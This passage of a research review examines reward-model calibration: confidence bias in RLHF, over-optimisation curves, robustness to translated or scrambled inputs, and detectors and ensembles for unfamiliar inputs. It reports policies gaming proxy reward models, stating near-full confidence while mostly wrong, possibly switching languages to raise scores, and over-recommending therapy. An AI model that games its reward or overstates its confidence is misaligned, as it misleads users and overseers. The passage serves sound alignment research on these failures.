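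The source of this bias is less clear. Leng and colleagues point out that the data used to train reward models generally contains no confidence ratings, so these lines are unusual inputs. A reward model might favour "Confidence: 9" because 9 out of 10 is a good mark in ordinary text, even if no rater compared two such lines.

Fein and colleagues repeated the test with the words "low", "medium" and "high", because some reward models favoured particular numbers. For each question, they recorded which word gave the right answer its highest score and whether the reward model ranked that answer first without a confidence line. The correlation between the two ranged from about zero to 0.35, so confidence was linked to correctness to some extent in the best reward models. Deleting the confidence directions raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in one reward model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13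 in another, where the deletion evidently also removed useful information. Deleting only half of the component avoided this loss.

### Two repairs

Leng and colleagues then trained Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B with PPO in several ways. An ordinary run used about 20,000 prompts, none of which asked the model to state its confidence. Another run added that request to a quarter of the single-turn prompts but kept the original reward model. Two other methods used the modified prompts and also changed the reward.

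PPO-M changes the reward model. It attaches both a high and a low rating to each answer and continues the reward model's training with the loss

−ln σ(r(better, high) − r(better, low)) − ln σ(r(worse, low) − r(worse, high))

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), as in the Bradley–Terry formula. The loss falls when a high rating raises the score of a better answer and lowers the score of a worse one.

PPO-C keeps the original reward model but removes the confidence line before scoring. Let r̂ be the score of the remaining answer, Δ a running average of recent scores, and s the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. The policy then receives

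reward = r̂ + 2 × (r̂ − Δ) × (s − 0.5)

which is the same as Δ + 2s × (r̂ − Δ). Confidence works like a stake in a bet. Suppose the running average is 1. An answer that scores 3 earns 5 at full confidence, 3 at half and 1 at zero, while an answer that scores −1 earns −3, −1 and 1. A policy that states zero confidence always receives the average, however good or bad its answer is.

Neither method uses correctness labels, which saves labelling work but ties confidence to the reward model's scores for quality. Neither encourages intermediate confidence, such as 60%. The PPO-C reward is linear in s, so when a response's expected score is slightly above average, the policy gains most by stating full confidence. Rewards based on correctness labels can avoid this problem.

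The table gives averages over the six tests for Llama3-8B when it answered without reasoning first. The tests covered mathematics, science, common sense, misconceptions, counting and professional knowledge.

| Version of Llama3-8B | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 51.5% | 0.43 | 0.55 |
| Ordinary PPO | 54.1% | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| PPO with confidence requests, original reward model | 53.8% | 0.46 | 0.51 |
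| PPO-M | 54.4% | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| PPO-C | 53.6% | 0.33 | 0.54 |

Llama's ECE was lower after ordinary PPO than after supervised fine-tuning in 9 of 12 comparisons, counting answers with and without reasoning, although Leng and colleagues write that PPO made calibration worse. Accuracy mostly rose too, which leaves less room for overconfidence. When Mistral answered without reasoning, its ECE rose on five of the six tests, but never by more than 0.017.

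Llama's stated confidence rose much more during PPO when the training prompts asked the model to state its confidence. Its average confidence was an estimated 94% after supervised fine-tuning, 95% after ordinary PPO and 99.7% after PPO with these prompts. The estimates add the model's expected calibration error (ECE) to its accuracy, which gives its average confidence if it is overconfident throughout. On school mathematics problems, the model trained with these prompts got about 10% right but claimed full confidence in practically every answer.

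PPO-M used the same prompts as that run and changed only the reward model, so comparing the two isolates the effect of the reward. With direct answers, PPO-M had the lower ECE on all six tests for both Llama and Mistral. This is good evidence that a biased reward model can make a policy overstate its confidence, at least in models of this size when they state confidence as a number on its own line.

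The repairs did little to help users tell right answers from wrong ones. Average AUROC stayed near 0.55, only slightly better than guessing. On one set of science questions, Mistral trained with PPO-M had an ECE of just 0.011 but an AUROC of 0.51. Its average confidence was close to its accuracy, but correct answers were hardly more likely to get higher confidence than incorrect ones.

A version of PPO-M for DPO did better. For Mistral's direct answers, it raised average AUROC from 0.55 to 0.61 and lowered average ECE from 0.40 to 0.26. Further training with ordinary DPO on the same answer pairs lowered ECE to 0.32, so over half of the improvement in calibration could have come from the extra data.

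### Scores that mean different things on different prompts

Even a reward model with no bias towards confidence can distort a policy's probabilities unevenly. In *InfAlign*, Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on Anthropic's helpfulness data and used it to score 100 answers to each of ten prompts. They call an answer's score calibrated if it equals the share of a language model's answers to the same prompt that the answer beats, so an answer that beats 80 of 100 should score 0.8. On most prompts the scores deviated considerably from calibration, by amounts that varied from prompt to prompt.

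This is compatible with the good calibration that Bai and colleagues found, because they compared scores with human choices, while Balashankar and colleagues compared them with the scores of other answers. The unevenness could still affect a policy's confidence, because a lead of 1 point might separate the best answer from an average one on one prompt and two average answers on another. Preference training with a fixed β multiplies the odds by the same factor in both cases. It may therefore sharpen the policy's probabilities much more on some prompts than on others, which a single temperature could not undo.

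Balashankar and colleagues replace each score with the share of 100 reference answers that it beats, which puts every prompt on the same scale from 0 to 1. The policies they trained this way won more comparisons against the starting model, but the experiments measured preference, not confidence. However, if all 100 answers to an easy question are right, their scores under this method can still run from 0 to 1, so training would reward small differences in style as strongly as the difference between a right and a wrong answer.

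Other work tries to make automatic judges report disagreement among people. In *Judging with Confidence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) trained language models to compare answers A and B and state the probability that a randomly chosen person would prefer B. The training needs only one vote per pair, and the reward is 1 minus the Brier score of the stated probability. If 70% of people prefer B, stating 0.7 gives an average reward of 0.79 and stating 1 gives only 0.70, so the judge does best by reporting the split. The training lowered expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.185 to 0.102 for Qwen-2.5-7B and from 0.118 to 0.088 for Gemma-2-9B. For Gemma, applying a single temperature to the token probabilities gave a slightly lower ECE of 0.083, but the predictions were further from the target shares.

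Li and colleagues took the target shares from votes by Gemini 2.5 Flash, not by people. The model voted ten times on each test pair, each time in the role of a randomly chosen persona. Their one test on human preferences compared the judges' verdicts with the majority among three experts, so it does not show whether the stated probabilities match the real spread of human opinion. A judge that matched this spread perfectly would still reproduce any preference people have for confident answers.

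### Do raters dislike hedging?

Zhou and colleagues looked for a preference for confident language in the data used to train the OpenAssistant reward model. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. Emphatic phrases were also slightly more common in rejected texts, at 2.95% against 2.72%. They conclude that annotators are biased against uncertainty but not in favour of emphasis.

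The difference is statistically significant but small. With equal numbers of chosen and rejected texts, about 53% of the texts containing hedges were rejected. This may not reflect a dislike of hedging, because a rater who cared only about correctness would also reject hedged answers more often, since they are more often wrong. In Zhou and colleagues' tests of chat models, 32% of hedged answers were right, compared with 53% of emphatic ones.

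Separating these explanations requires adding hedges to answers without changing their content. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) did this and found that human judges, when asked whether an answer was correct, went by its content and not the hedge. Automatic judges were less reliable, even with a reference answer. Llama-3-8B accepted 95% of GPT-4's correct answers without added hedges but only 48% with them. The larger Llama-3-70B dropped only from 95% to 92%.

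Raters are usually asked which answer they like better, and people may choose differently then than when they judge correctness. But the result raises the possibility that some of the bias comes from automatic judges, which many developers now use instead of human raters.

Instructions to raters could also matter. A scoring guide reproduced in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) gives "I don't know" 3 points out of 5, a confident answer with major errors 2, and a confident answer that is entirely wrong 1. Under this guide, the honest reply about the presidential election would probably score higher than the polished one.

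The link from raters to reward models is therefore the weakest part of the usual explanation. Fein and colleagues showed that reward models penalise hedging, and Leng and colleagues showed that changing a biased reward model changes the confidence a policy states. None of these experiments shows that raters' choices created the bias. One test would be to train two reward models on the same comparisons, but balance hedges between chosen and rejected answers for only one. Zhou and colleagues suggest swapping labels in the data as a remedy, but warn that this could introduce new biases.

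The effect on ordinary hedging is also less certain than the effect on numerical ratings. Zhou and colleagues found that the base and supervised versions of GPT-3 hedged more often than they used emphatic phrases, while the version trained with RLHF did the opposite. This fits the explanation, but the researchers compared released models whose training may have differed in other ways.

Overconfidence can also have causes other than biased reward models. Supervised fine-tuning can damage calibration before any reward model is involved. A reasoning model trained with the right-or-wrong grading that Kalai and colleagues criticise could learn to guess even if no rater compared its answers.

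## How accurate reward models are on unfamiliar inputs

A reward model learns from comparisons between answers that earlier models wrote, and preference training then changes the answers it has to score. Suppose raters compared replies of 50 to 200 words and usually preferred the longer one. The reward model may learn that longer replies are better, which is roughly true in that range. A policy trained on its scores will write longer and longer replies, and the data contains no comparisons showing that the rule fails at 800 words. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives length as an example of this problem and mentions that OpenAI's trained policies sometimes wrote very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

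Training also makes the reward model's rare mistakes common. Suppose one answer in a thousand is bad but gets a higher score than any good answer. A test on a hundred random answers would probably miss the problem. But if a developer generates 1,000 answers and keeps the highest-scoring one, there is a 63% chance that it is bad. Reinforcement learning has a similar effect because it raises the probability of the highest-scoring answers.

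### Translated and scrambled summaries

In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) measured accuracy and calibration on unfamiliar inputs. They used a small open reward model from the OpenAssistant project and a set of comparisons in which people had chosen the better of two summaries of a text. The model's confidence was the probability that the Bradley–Terry formula gave to the higher-scoring summary, so it could not fall below 50%. To make the inputs unfamiliar, they machine-translated the source texts, the summaries or both into French, German and Spanish, one language at a time, and averaged the results.

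| Translated part | Accuracy | ECE | Estimated average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | 0.145 | 87% |
| Source texts only | 70.3% | 0.108 | 81% |
| Summaries only | 65.7% | 0.200 | 86% |
| Both | 64.4% | 0.198 | 84% |

The last column estimates confidence by adding ECE to accuracy, which assumes overconfidence throughout. By this estimate, translating the summaries lowered accuracy by 6.6 points but confidence by only about 1 point. Translating the source texts lowered accuracy by 2 points and confidence by almost 6. Calibration improved in the second case only because confidence fell more than accuracy did.

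LeVine and colleagues varied the distance from the training data by randomly inserting, deleting or replacing words with increasing probability. When they changed a few words in the summaries, accuracy fell while confidence stayed high, so calibration got worse. With heavier changes, confidence fell quickly to near accuracy, and calibration was better than on the unchanged summaries. The translated summaries gave results similar to those for summaries with about 15% of their words changed. They suspect that the underlying model had learned enough French, German and Spanish before its reward training for the translations to be fairly familiar.

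The pattern plausibly arises because confidence depends only on the gap between two scores. A lightly damaged summary still has the length and style of a summary, so the reward model can give one of the pair a much higher score even if the damage has removed what made it better. When most of the words are random, both summaries are nonsense and probably get similar scores, which the formula turns into a confidence near 50%, and accuracy also approaches 50%. A reward model with 52% confidence and 50% accuracy has an ECE of only 0.02, but it is no better than chance at choosing between answers.

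Changing the source texts had surprisingly little effect on the reward model's accuracy and confidence. Even when every word was random, both fell less than the researchers expected. The model apparently scored summaries largely without regard to the source texts, so its robustness to strange prompts is not reassuring.

The experiment covers one reward model and one task, and LeVine and colleagues do not claim that random word changes represent any real shift. They also point out that the original human choice may no longer be right once most of the words are random, which weakens the result for distant inputs, where calibration looked excellent. The result for nearby inputs has better support because translation produced it too, although machine translation may also have blurred real differences between summaries. Nearby inputs matter more for preference training, since a policy's answers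 usually remain fluent as they move away from the training data.

### Scoring a policy with a second reward model

Bai and colleagues looked for the same problem in answers that a policy produces during training. They split their comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then trained a policy against one reward model and scored its answers with the other. If the policy were really improving, both scores should rise together.

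When a policy was trained against one 52-billion-parameter reward model and also scored by a second, the two scores agreed closely for roughly the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used for training gave higher average scores, because the policy had started to gain from quirks that the second did not share. Larger reward models were more robust across seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. Small policies trained against equally small reward models eventually scored poorly on the largest reward model.

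Both halves of the data came from the same crowdworkers and the same kinds of answers, so the two reward models could share many errors. If both favour confident wording, for example, their scores will agree no matter how far the policy exploits it. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that a group of evaluators' scores alone cannot reveal an error that all of them share. The gap that Bai and colleagues measured therefore probably understates the problem.

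Crowdworkers also compared versions of a policy saved at different points in training. The policy improved, but by much less than its reward scores predicted. Much of the discrepancy arose because the policy wrote only the last reply during training, in conversations that other models had produced. In the crowdworkers' conversations, the models under test wrote every reply, and scores were lower. The remainder may reflect errors in the reward model, or the fact that preferences don't always fit on a single scale.

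Some of Anthropic's earlier policies recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed the slightest displeasure. Bai and colleagues explain that the policies' harmlessness scores had reached the top of the range in the comparison data. Crowdworkers had been choosing the *more* harmful of two replies, so the data contained many examples of what to avoid and few of excellent replies to sensitive questions.

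### The curve of over-optimisation

Checking every stage of training with human raters is expensive, so Gao and colleagues replaced them with a fixed 6-billion-parameter reward model, the "gold" reward model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, and trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those pairs. They then optimised a policy against a proxy and measured the result with the gold model. They optimised either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

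They measured the policy's distance from its starting point as d, the square root of the KL divergence. Bai and colleagues explain why the square root is natural: a small change to a model alters the reward in proportion to its size but the KL divergence in proportion to its square. The gold score, counted from zero at the start, followed these curves:

best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × ln d)

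The constant α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how strongly further optimisation reduces the gain. Setting the derivative to zero gives a peak at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and d = exp(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gold score under reinforcement learning peaks at about 1.36 when d = 2.7. By d = 7.4 it has fallen back to zero, so the policy is no better than before training, although its proxy score has typically kept rising.

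Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted results for n up to 60,000. Their reinforcement learning formula probably fails very close to the start of training, where its slope is infinite.

Several of their results bear on what a developer can do about the decline:

- Larger proxies had a smaller β, so their gold scores held up for longer.
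- With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Training four times on the same comparisons did not help, while collecting four times as many did.
- A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance.
- A KL penalty did not improve the gold score at any given distance. It only made the policy stop moving sooner, much like ending training early, though the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings.

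Random error in the proxy is not enough by itself to explain why quality falls. Suppose the proxy score is the true score plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. An answer that scores 2 points above average on the proxy is then, on average, only 1 point above average in true score, but answers with higher proxy scores are still better on average. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the decline mainly to answers moving outside the proxy's training distribution. This explanation is reasonable, but they did not measure how unfamiliar the answers were, and noise with rare, very large errors could also cause a decline.

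The gold model and the proxies also shared an architecture, which may make them more alike than a reward model and a person. The problem also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the reinforcement learning curve also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score, and that this curve had half the error of a quadratic one. Correcting for answer length did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

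### How much the comparisons can support

Gao and colleagues found no neat rule for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one from a simplified model in which the quality of each answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The best of N such answers is on average about σ√(2 ln N) better than a typical one. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and reveal nothing about any others. If a share p of all answers is relevant to a given prompt, and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows, the average gain in true quality satisfies

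gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

For example, with 100,000 comparisons and p = 0.01, the logarithm is about 7.6, so allowing a divergence above 7.6 cannot raise this limit. A hundred times as many comparisons would raise the limit by only 27%.

The experiments used a reward model with 70 billion parameters to label up to 300,000 comparisons between answers from a Qwen3 model. Researchers trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on these labels and measured the highest true score each could reach on new prompts. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for one based on √M. A curve based on ln M explained almost as much, at 99.0%, but √(ln M) had a clearer advantage for the larger proxies. Returns from extra data therefore diminish quickly. The experiments selected or reweighted existing answers and did not train a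 policy or use human preferences.

The theory also assumes that developers know nothing about the quality of the answers when they choose which ones to compare. Bai and colleagues had already tried choosing answers after learning something about their quality.

### Fresh comparisons from the current policy

In each round, the researchers train the best policy they can, ask crowdworkers to compare its replies, add these comparisons to the old ones, and train a new reward model and a new policy. The new comparisons cover the high-scoring replies that the old data lacked. Reinforcement learning tends to make a policy's replies less varied, so the researchers show crowdworkers replies from several versions of the policy at once.

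Crowdworkers clearly preferred the resulting policies, but these also had about 20% more data and better training settings. To control for this, Bai and colleagues trained two policies of 52 billion parameters for helpfulness only, with identical settings and about 44,000 comparisons each. One policy used only comparisons between replies from the original model. The other used a mixture, with a third from the original model, a third from replies that an early reward model had picked as the best of several (usually 16), and a third from policies trained by reinforcement learning. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture.

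The choice of answers to compare therefore matters as well as the number of comparisons. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the best-of-16 replies from that of the policies' own replies. Bai and colleagues also think their crowdworkers probably improved during the project, which would have made the later comparisons more reliable.

Even with fresh data, the final reward model agreed with crowdworkers less often on the new replies than on the old ones. It agreed on 74% of comparisons between the original model's replies, 70% between best-of-n replies and 67% between the trained policies' replies.

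Gao and colleagues use their curve to estimate what repeated collection could achieve. If a developer covers the distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the total gold score becomes

k × (d/k) × (α − β × ln(d/k)) = d × (α − β × ln d + β × ln k)

The benefit of k rounds over a single round is β × d × ln k. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, a single round to d = 7.4 gains nothing, while four rounds to the same distance gain about 5.1. This assumes that α and β stay the same in every round, which is doubtful if comparisons get harder. The formula also predicts unlimited gains as k grows, so it must fail at some point, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge.

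### Reworded and translated tests of newer reward models

Reward models have become much better at standard tests since these experiments, but they lose some of that accuracy when the wording changes. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) altered RewardBench in 28 ways that should not change which answer is better, then tested ten of its highest-ranked reward models. The alterations included paraphrases, typos, extra quotation marks and misleading comments in computer code. Accuracy fell substantially for both small and large models, in some cases to well below chance.

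In RewardBench's mathematics problems, the right answer always appears in a box and the wrong one under a heading. Swapping the two formats could reduce accuracy from over 95% to 73%, so some of the original accuracy probably came from recognising the format. The most accurate of the seven reward models that output a score also lost its lead under 18 of the 28 alterations.

Wu and colleagues also trained a reward model to give similar scores to an answer and its paraphrase. If s is the human rating of an answer, the training loss is

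(r(answer) − s)² + 10 × (r(answer) − r(paraphrase))²

The table shows accuracy on the original test and on the altered versions.

| Type of question | Ordinary training | Training with paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 78.3% | 90.5% → 82.6% |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% → 54.1% | 66.4% → 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% → 75.3% | 78.9% → 73.1% |
| Mathematics and code | 86.6% → 65.9% | 84.9% → 69.1% |

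The new reward model lost less accuracy in every category, even though most of the alterations were not paraphrases. However, it was less accurate on the original questions, and on safety questions it was less accurate on both the original and altered versions. Its training data contained no questions aimed at safety. When Wu and colleagues used each reward model to pick the best of 64 answers, a Llama model acting as judge rated the new one's choices better in up to 59% of cases.

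Translation also reduces accuracy, though newer reward models perform better. Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024), in *M-RewardBench*, translated RewardBench into 23 languages. Reward models that output a score lost more than 8% on average, similar to the loss LeVine and colleagues found when they translated both texts and summaries. General language models used as judges lost about 3%. *mR3* (2025) reported that reward models trained only on English led on English tests but fell behind on multilingual ones, and that training in many languages narrowed the gap. *CroCo* (2026) found that a newer reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, outperformed those Gureja and colleagues tested. At least part of the loss therefore comes from the choice of training data.

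Accuracy is lower on harder comparisons, even when the inputs are not especially unfamiliar. Gureja and colleagues asked GPT-4o to pick the better of two German-to-English translations. It was right 87% of the time when human ratings of the two were far apart and 71% of the time when they were close. A well-calibrated judge would be less confident about the close pairs.

The loss of accuracy that LeVine and colleagues saw thus also appears in newer reward models. These later tests measured only how often the better answer got the higher score, not ECE, so they do not check LeVine and colleagues' finding that calibration is worst on slightly unfamiliar inputs.

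A reward model's scores can also shift a great deal between languages while its rankings stay correct. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026) tested four reward models and four language models acting as judges on the same questions and answers in 23 languages. Accuracy was generally high, but scores tended to be higher in languages with less text on the web. With one threshold for all languages, a Skywork reward model accepted 23% of safety answers in English and 67% in Ukrainian. It scored one bad answer −4.51 in English and +3.57 in Ukrainian, although it ranked the better answer first in both languages. The pairwise training formula allows this because it does not constrain how scores in one language relate to those in another.

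Scores tended to be higher in languages where the underlying model found the text more surprising. Within a single language, however, more surprising chat answers tended to score lower, so unfamiliarity does not consistently raise or lower scores. Zhou, Resck and colleagues warn that a policy might learn to raise its reward by switching languages. Their experiment doesn't test this directly, because they translated each question along with its answers, while a policy can change only the answer.

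Adjusting the scores separately for each language reduced the differences in acceptance rates by 61% on average. The adjustment requires software that identifies the language correctly. When the researchers wrapped Hindi text in English, a common language detector labelled 44% of the prompts as English, and the share of answers accepted under the English threshold rose from 50% to 75%.

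## Ways to detect unfamiliar inputs and how well they work

A reward model's errors on unfamiliar text would do less harm if software could recognise that text. Leike and colleagues suggested passing unfamiliar text to a person. A developer could also lower the reward for unfamiliar answers during training, or block an unfamiliar request before a chat assistant replies. Each option needs a number that is usually higher for unfamiliar inputs. Researchers have mostly computed this number from a model's internal activations, the size of a reward model's scores, or disagreement among several reward models.

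### Distance from familiar prompts

Bai and colleagues wanted to reject strange or harmful requests without having to list every kind of harm in advance. When a language model reads a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. The researchers took these lists for prompts from their helpfulness data and calculated their average μ and their covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much each activation varies and how the activations vary together. A new prompt with activations x then gets the score

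score = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

This is the squared Mahalanobis distance. Unlike ordinary distance, it accounts for the activations' variances and correlations. Suppose there are only two activations, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9, so they usually rise and fall together. A prompt at (2, 2) scores 4.2 and a prompt at (2, −2) scores 80, although both are the same ordinary distance from the mean.

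Bai and colleagues improved on this by subtracting a second distance, calculated with a covariance matrix that ignores the correlations. In the example, the second distance is 8 for both prompts, so their scores become −3.8 and 72. The subtraction discounts activations that are merely large, so the score mainly reflects unusual combinations. Their method gave better results than the standard formula in every layer of every model they tested.

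The detectors had to separate unseen helpfulness prompts from prompts that crowdworkers had written to provoke bad behaviour. Detection improved with model size, and in the large models the middle layers worked best, with the 52-billion-parameter model reaching the highest AUROC, about 0.85.

A detector with an AUROC of 0.85 can still flag many helpful prompts by mistake. If the scores of both groups followed bell curves of equal width, a detector that caught half of the harmful prompts would also flag about 7% of the helpful ones. Among 10,000 prompts, of which 100 were harmful, it would catch 50 and wrongly flag about 700. To catch 95% of the harmful prompts, it would have to flag 57% of the helpful ones.

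A few examples of harmful prompts improved detection more than a much larger model did. The researchers trained a linear classifier on the activations to separate the helpfulness prompts from ten harmful ones, copying the harmful prompts many times to balance the two groups. AUROC rose to 0.94 for the largest model. A 13-million-parameter model reached 0.86, about the same as the 52-billion-parameter model without examples.

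These results don't establish that the detector responds to novelty. The only unfamiliar prompts in the test were harmful ones, which differ from requests for help in topic and tone as well as in being absent from the reference data. A harmless question on a subject the crowdworkers never raised might also get a high score, and a request for help with fraud might get a low one if it read like an ordinary accounting question. Bai and colleagues plausibly suggest that the distance could catch other unusual content, but they tested only harmful prompts. Once the detector has seen ten harmful prompts, it is a topic classifier, so its result of 0.94 doesn't measure how well it detects unfamiliar inputs in general.

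A prompt's large distance from the helpfulness data does not mean that a reward model will make mistakes on it. Anthropic trained some of its reward models on the helpful and harmful data together, so their training data included prompts far from the helpfulness data. In addition, the detector scored prompts, whereas preference training mainly changes the answers.

### The energy score

Measuring distance requires access to a model's activations and to text like its training data, and developers often release neither. LeVine and colleagues therefore borrowed a detector from research on classifiers that needs only the reward model's scores for two answers:

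energy = −ln(exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

LeVine and colleagues treated the two answers as classes. The energy is high when both answers have low scores. A classifier tends to give a class a high score when the input resembles training examples of that class, so low scores for every class suggest that the input is unlike the training examples.

They tested the detector on the machine-translated summaries that had made their reward model less accurate. The last column of the table gives the false positive rate at 95%, which in this field usually means the share of unfamiliar inputs that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones. Random guessing would therefore score 95%.

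| Translated part | AUROC | False positive rate at 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Source texts only | 63.1% | 71.5% |
| Summaries only | 72.8% | 71.5% |
| Both | 77.1% | 60.2% |

On this reading, the detector would classify most of the French, German and Spanish text as familiar, although ordinary language-identification software can tell French from English with far fewer errors. The low figure for translated source texts matters least, because translating them did little harm to the reward model's accuracy. Translating the summaries did more harm, and the detector still missed most of the translated summaries.

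The energy score detected altered text better as the researchers changed more words at random, but translations were again about as hard to detect as text with only a few words changed. The score is therefore weak on slightly unfamiliar summaries, where the reward model was most overconfident. It still detected altered text better than the reward model's own confidence did.

The energy score also depends on the overall level of a reward model's scores, which training on comparisons does not determine. Suppose a reward model scores two answers to one prompt 3 and 2, and two answers to another prompt 0 and −1. The Bradley–Terry formula predicts the same preference for both pairs, 0.73, because the scores differ by 1 each time. The energies are −3.31 and −0.31, so the detector treats the second pair as much less familiar. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?*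 that the free constant in the scores can differ from one prompt to the next.

An ordinary classifier's probabilities also depend only on differences between scores, yet the energy score often works well there. Training on differences therefore doesn't guarantee a useful energy score, but it may still produce one. However, the level of a reward model's scores may also reflect the quality of the answers. Two excellent answers on an unfamiliar subject may both score high, and two poor answers on a familiar subject, such as cooking, may both score low. The detector would then classify the first pair as familiar and the second as unfamiliar.

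This weakness would matter most during preference training, which raises a policy's scores and so lowers the energy. A policy that learned to exploit the reward model would look more familiar as its scores rose. LeVine and colleagues did not test the detector on a trained policy's answers. Zhou, Resck and colleagues found that newer reward models tended to give higher scores in languages with less text on the web, so the energy score would also tend to rate those languages as more familiar than English.

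### Disagreement among reward models

An ensemble of reward models, meaning several models trained for the same task, can in principle show whether a predicted preference of 50% comes from divided opinion or from a lack of relevant training data. The models usually differ in their random starting values, in the order or selection of their training data, or in both. If five of them all predict 50%, people are probably split. If their predictions range from 10% to 90%, the training data did not determine the answer, and each model generalised differently.

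*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compares three ways of combining the ensemble members' scores into one reward. The mean rule averages the scores, and the worst-case rule takes the lowest. The variance-penalised rule subtracts λ times the variance of the scores from their mean, where λ sets how much disagreement lowers the reward. The table applies the rules to three invented answers, with λ = 0.5.

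| Scores from five reward models | Mean | Worst case | Variance-penalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2, 2, −3 | 1.0 | −3.0 | −1.0 |
| 0.8 from every model | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 6 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

The mean rule ranks the first answer above the second, while both cautious rules reverse this because one member gave the first answer a low score. The third answer has a high mean only because one member gave it a high score. The worst-case rule ignores that score. The variance-penalised rule rates the answer lower still, at 0, although no member scored it below 1.

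The free constant also causes a problem when members' scores are compared directly. If one member scores every answer to a prompt 4 points lower than the others, its score will always be the minimum. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a small penalty to the training loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each comparison towards zero. The mean rule doesn't need this penalty to rank answers to the same prompt, because a constant shifts all their scores equally.

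### Does disagreement track error?

*Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022), the earliest of these studies, had the least encouraging result. Gleave and Irving wanted to save labelling effort by asking people to compare only the pairs of summaries on which an ensemble disagreed most. They simulated this by letting the ensemble choose 4,096 comparisons from an existing collection of about 93,000, but the resulting reward models were no more accurate than ones trained on randomly chosen comparisons.

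That could have happened because all the comparisons were about equally informative, so the researchers also tested whether disagreement tracked error. They trained one reward model on all the human comparisons and treated its probabilities as the true ones. They then trained ensembles on part of the data, with labels drawn from those probabilities, and measured each prediction's error as its KL divergence from the true probability. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was about 0.25 with three members and reached at most 0.36 with 42, which corresponds to about 13% of the variation.

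The ensemble's average predictions were well calibrated over the whole dataset, but this didn't mean the ensemble could identify the particular comparisons it was likely to get wrong. Gleave and Irving suspect that the members were too similar, because they all started from the same pretrained language model and changed little during fine-tuning. They tested only summarisation, with models of at most 1.3 billion parameters.

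Coste and colleagues tested whether an ensemble makes a better target for optimisation. This is a more forgiving test, because a detector can miss many errors and still help if it catches the extreme ones that optimisation steers towards. Following Gao and colleagues, they used a 7-billion-parameter gold model to label the comparisons for five smaller proxies. In some runs they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human raters.

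The best-of-n experiments used up to 12,500 answers per prompt. Neither cautious rule led to over-optimisation, and the mean rule did so only when labels had been flipped. Compared with the average result for a single reward model, ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones.

Over-optimisation was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning, where the cautious rules reduced it but did not stop it without a KL penalty. A small penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01, was enough and had no notable effect on performance. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, and at that strength the policy improved much less. Using an ensemble added to the gains from larger reward models and more data.

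### Mistakes that all members share

The gold model in these experiments both supplied the labels and scored the results, and any label errors were random, so nothing would have pushed every ensemble member towards the same mistake. Human preference data could well do so, and Eisenstein and colleagues used human comparisons for a summarisation task and a chat task.

They also tested Gleave and Irving's suspicion about shared pretraining. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, changing only the random seed. For each task, they then trained five reward models from each language model, giving 25 per task and size. The reward models in each group of 25 were almost equally accurate on ordinary test comparisons. On summaries, for example, accuracy at the middle size averaged 69.3% with a standard deviation of 0.7 points.

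The reward models disagreed once the researchers used them to choose answers. At every size, two reward models built from different pretrained models picked different answers as the best of 16 more than half the time. When one reward model chose an answer, others built from the same pretrained model scored it higher than those built from different ones did. This agreement came partly from shared errors, so an ensemble built from one pretrained model will tend to underestimate its uncertainty.

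During reinforcement learning on summaries, agreement among the reward models fell, particularly when the KL penalty was small. This is good evidence that disagreement responds to the shift that preference training causes. Ensembles did better than single reward models, and those whose members were pretrained separately did better than those whose members shared pretraining. However, pretraining five language models is far too expensive for most developers.

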